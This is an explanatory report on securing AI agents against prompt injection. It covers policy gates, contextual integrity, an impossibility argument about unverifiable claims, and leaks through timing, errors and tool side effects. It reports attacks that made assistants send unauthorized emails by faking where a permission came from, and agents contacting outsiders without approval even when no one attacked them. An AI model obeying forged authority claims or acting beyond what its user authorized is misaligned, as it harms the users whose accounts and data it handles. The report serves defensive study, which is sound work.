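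The attacks got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The first adaptive email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Successful attacks generally misrepresented where a permission came from, so the assistant mistook an outsider's claim for the user's own instruction. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

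The assistant had no gate, so these are rates for the model alone. A gate whose rules came from the user's request would have denied the email tool for a task that only needed a summary, however convincing the claim. It would have helped less if the user had said "deal with my email", since that request might permit a reply.

Agents also overstepped when nobody attacked them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorized with an unauthorized request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact without approval 65% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A gate could enforce that requirement exactly by checking each recipient's address.

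### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, a theory from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that bases privacy on the norms of particular social settings. Under this theory, sharing information isn't a loss of privacy in itself. A patient's symptoms may properly go to a doctor, but sharing them with an employer would usually violate the patient's expectations.

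*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters of a norm in this theory: the subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. The subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent or a legal duty. Changing any one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

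Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. For the broken lamp, the parameters might be as follows:

| Parameter | In the refund request | What a gate could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer | Whether a verified address matches the order |
| Recipient | Whoever gets the money | Whether it goes back to the original card |
| Subject | The merchant and customer whose interests are at stake | The order and payment account |
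| Information type | A refund of 40 dollars | The function and amount |
| Transmission principle | The merchant refunds goods that arrive broken | Nothing, unless a trusted record shows the damage |

The gate can check most of the request exactly. But the tool call doesn't contain the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may be shared, so the lying customer succeeds by giving a false one.

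### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. For any parameter, an attacker can make a claim that, if true, would make the action appropriate. The policy must either accept such claims, including false ones, or reject them, including true ones. Even if all five parameters are correct, an attacker can invent a reason why the action serves the user's interests, such as that an important client is about to leave.

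They also prove a more exact version. Consider two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things. In one the claim is true and the action appropriate, and in the other an attacker has made the claim up. If p is the probability that the agent acts on what it observes, p is the same in both situations, so

P(act when the claim is false) + P(block when the claim is true) = p + (1 − p) = 1

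At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. For a gate with fixed rules, p is 0 or 1, so it always makes one of the two errors. A better model or a more elaborate rule can't help unless it has more information.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show this for every agent. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The result also applies to people, since a clerk with the same email and no other evidence would face the same choice.

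### Where a trusted record exists

Checking a claim can give the agent different observations in the two situations, and then the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email requesting a travel refund that the department head has supposedly approved. If the company keeps approvals in a database that neither outsiders nor the agent can alter, the gate can allow the refund only when it finds an approval matching the traveller, the trip and the amount, however the email is worded. *AGATE* (2026) includes a refund scenario in which the attack works only if the agent treats an assertion as an authoritative grant. A gate that required the grant itself would stop this attack.

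The record has to be complete as well as secure. If the department head approves the trip by phone and nobody records the approval, the gate will block a legitimate refund. Someone can fix that by adding the approval, but there may be no record of the lamp's condition anywhere.

The merchant could ask for the lamp back and have the warehouse inspect it before the agent pays. The gate could then require an inspection entry. This costs postage and delays every honest customer, so it makes more sense for a 450-dollar sofa than for a 40-dollar lamp.

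Another solution is to move the legitimate action to a different channel. A rule that no email can change the payout account blocks almost nothing the merchant needs, because the merchant can register a new bank account in person. The impossibility argument applies when true and false claims have to arrive through the same channel, as customer complaints usually do.

The theorem also doesn't account for how often each error happens or what it costs. If 2% of claims for $40 refunds are false, paying all of them loses the merchant an average of 80 cents per claim, which may be cheaper than investigating. At the same rate, paying every $40,000 claim would lose an average of $800 per claim. Attackers would also learn that the merchant pays without checking, so the share of false claims might rise.

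The argument therefore holds for claims that no trusted record can confirm or refute, and a merchant can limit the loss from such claims with caps and totals. It doesn't show that an attacker can always get the payout account changed.

### Misleading text

When an agent answers its user in words, the gate has no tool call to check. *Sapien* reports that 36% of the successful AgentDojo attacks it analyzed had the same goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence. The sentence did no damage in the benchmark, but a person may act on a false statement.

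Suppose the merchant asks for a summary of the week's mail, and an injection makes the agent report that the bank has moved the merchant's account to a new number. The agent proposes no change to the payout account. The merchant trusts the summary and adds the stranger's number to the verified list. The next proposal to use that account will pass the gate, because the merchant has changed the policy through the proper channel.

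A gate can still control some of what goes into an answer. Bhattarai and Vu treat the channel that shows answers to users as a destination with its own label, so a public chat can't receive text generated from confidential sources. They don't claim to sanitize free text perfectly, and a label wouldn't show whether a summary is true. If each statement linked to the original email, the merchant could check it.

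### Leaks through permitted behaviour

An agent can reveal private information without sending it. When it accepts a meeting, for example, the other person learns that the user is free at that time. *Trident*'s guarantee doesn't cover such disclosures, because its budgets limit only how far outsiders can steer the agent.

Pandey and colleagues describe a less obvious leak. A scheduling assistant is allowed to tell others when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if that slot holds a confidential interview. Each message contains only a permitted free slot, but the choice of day depends on why the user is busy.

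A gate that examines one run can't identify this leak, because a harmless assistant might also have offered Thursday. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which looks at single runs and never raises a false alarm will miss every leak of this kind. In their test case, nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the leak when they saw two runs side by side. A gate could block all messages after the assistant reads the reasons in the calendar, but that would stop honest scheduling too.

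Errors and timing can leak information in a similar way. If an agent stops with an error only when a private record meets some condition, an outsider who notices the missing reply learns something about the record. A longer delay before a reply can reveal the same information, which is why Dongol's results depended on whether the attacker could observe timing.

CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks in their own design, according to Narisetty and colleagues. One came from behaviour that depended indirectly on private data, and another from errors that an attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed a timing leak, which their software reduces. Each observation may reveal very little, but an attacker who can repeat the process can combine the results. Preventing these leaks means making the agent's visible behaviour less dependent on private data, which a check on function names and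 arguments doesn't do.

### Effects that never pass through the gate

A gate checks the call it receives, not everything the tool then does. *Agenra* explicitly assumes that tools have only the effects the developer has declared. If `issue_refund` also emails the customer a receipt containing text from the complaint, a gate that checks the order and the amount won't examine that email. The merchant has to find out what each tool does and either remove any extra effect or turn it into a separate call.

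The problem is worst for tools that run programs. *Sapien* contrasts a payment function, whose arguments state the recipient and the amount, with a function that accepts any Python code. A rule on arguments can restrict the payment precisely, but predicting what arbitrary code will do requires analysing the program. The researchers disabled one such tool in their Toolathlon tests. Where an agent needs to run code, O'Reilly recommends controls on outgoing connections and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

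Even reading a web page can have an outside effect, because the request can carry private data to the site's owner, as in Dongol's email summarizer. Policies often leave reading unrestricted because nobody knows in advance which pages a task will need. Unrestricted reading accounted for 16.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that got past Sapien. In these attacks, the attacker's goal was only to have the agent visit a chosen address. The only AgentDojo attack that succeeded against *Trident* with a careful simulated user was also a page visit, which the policy allowed without approval.
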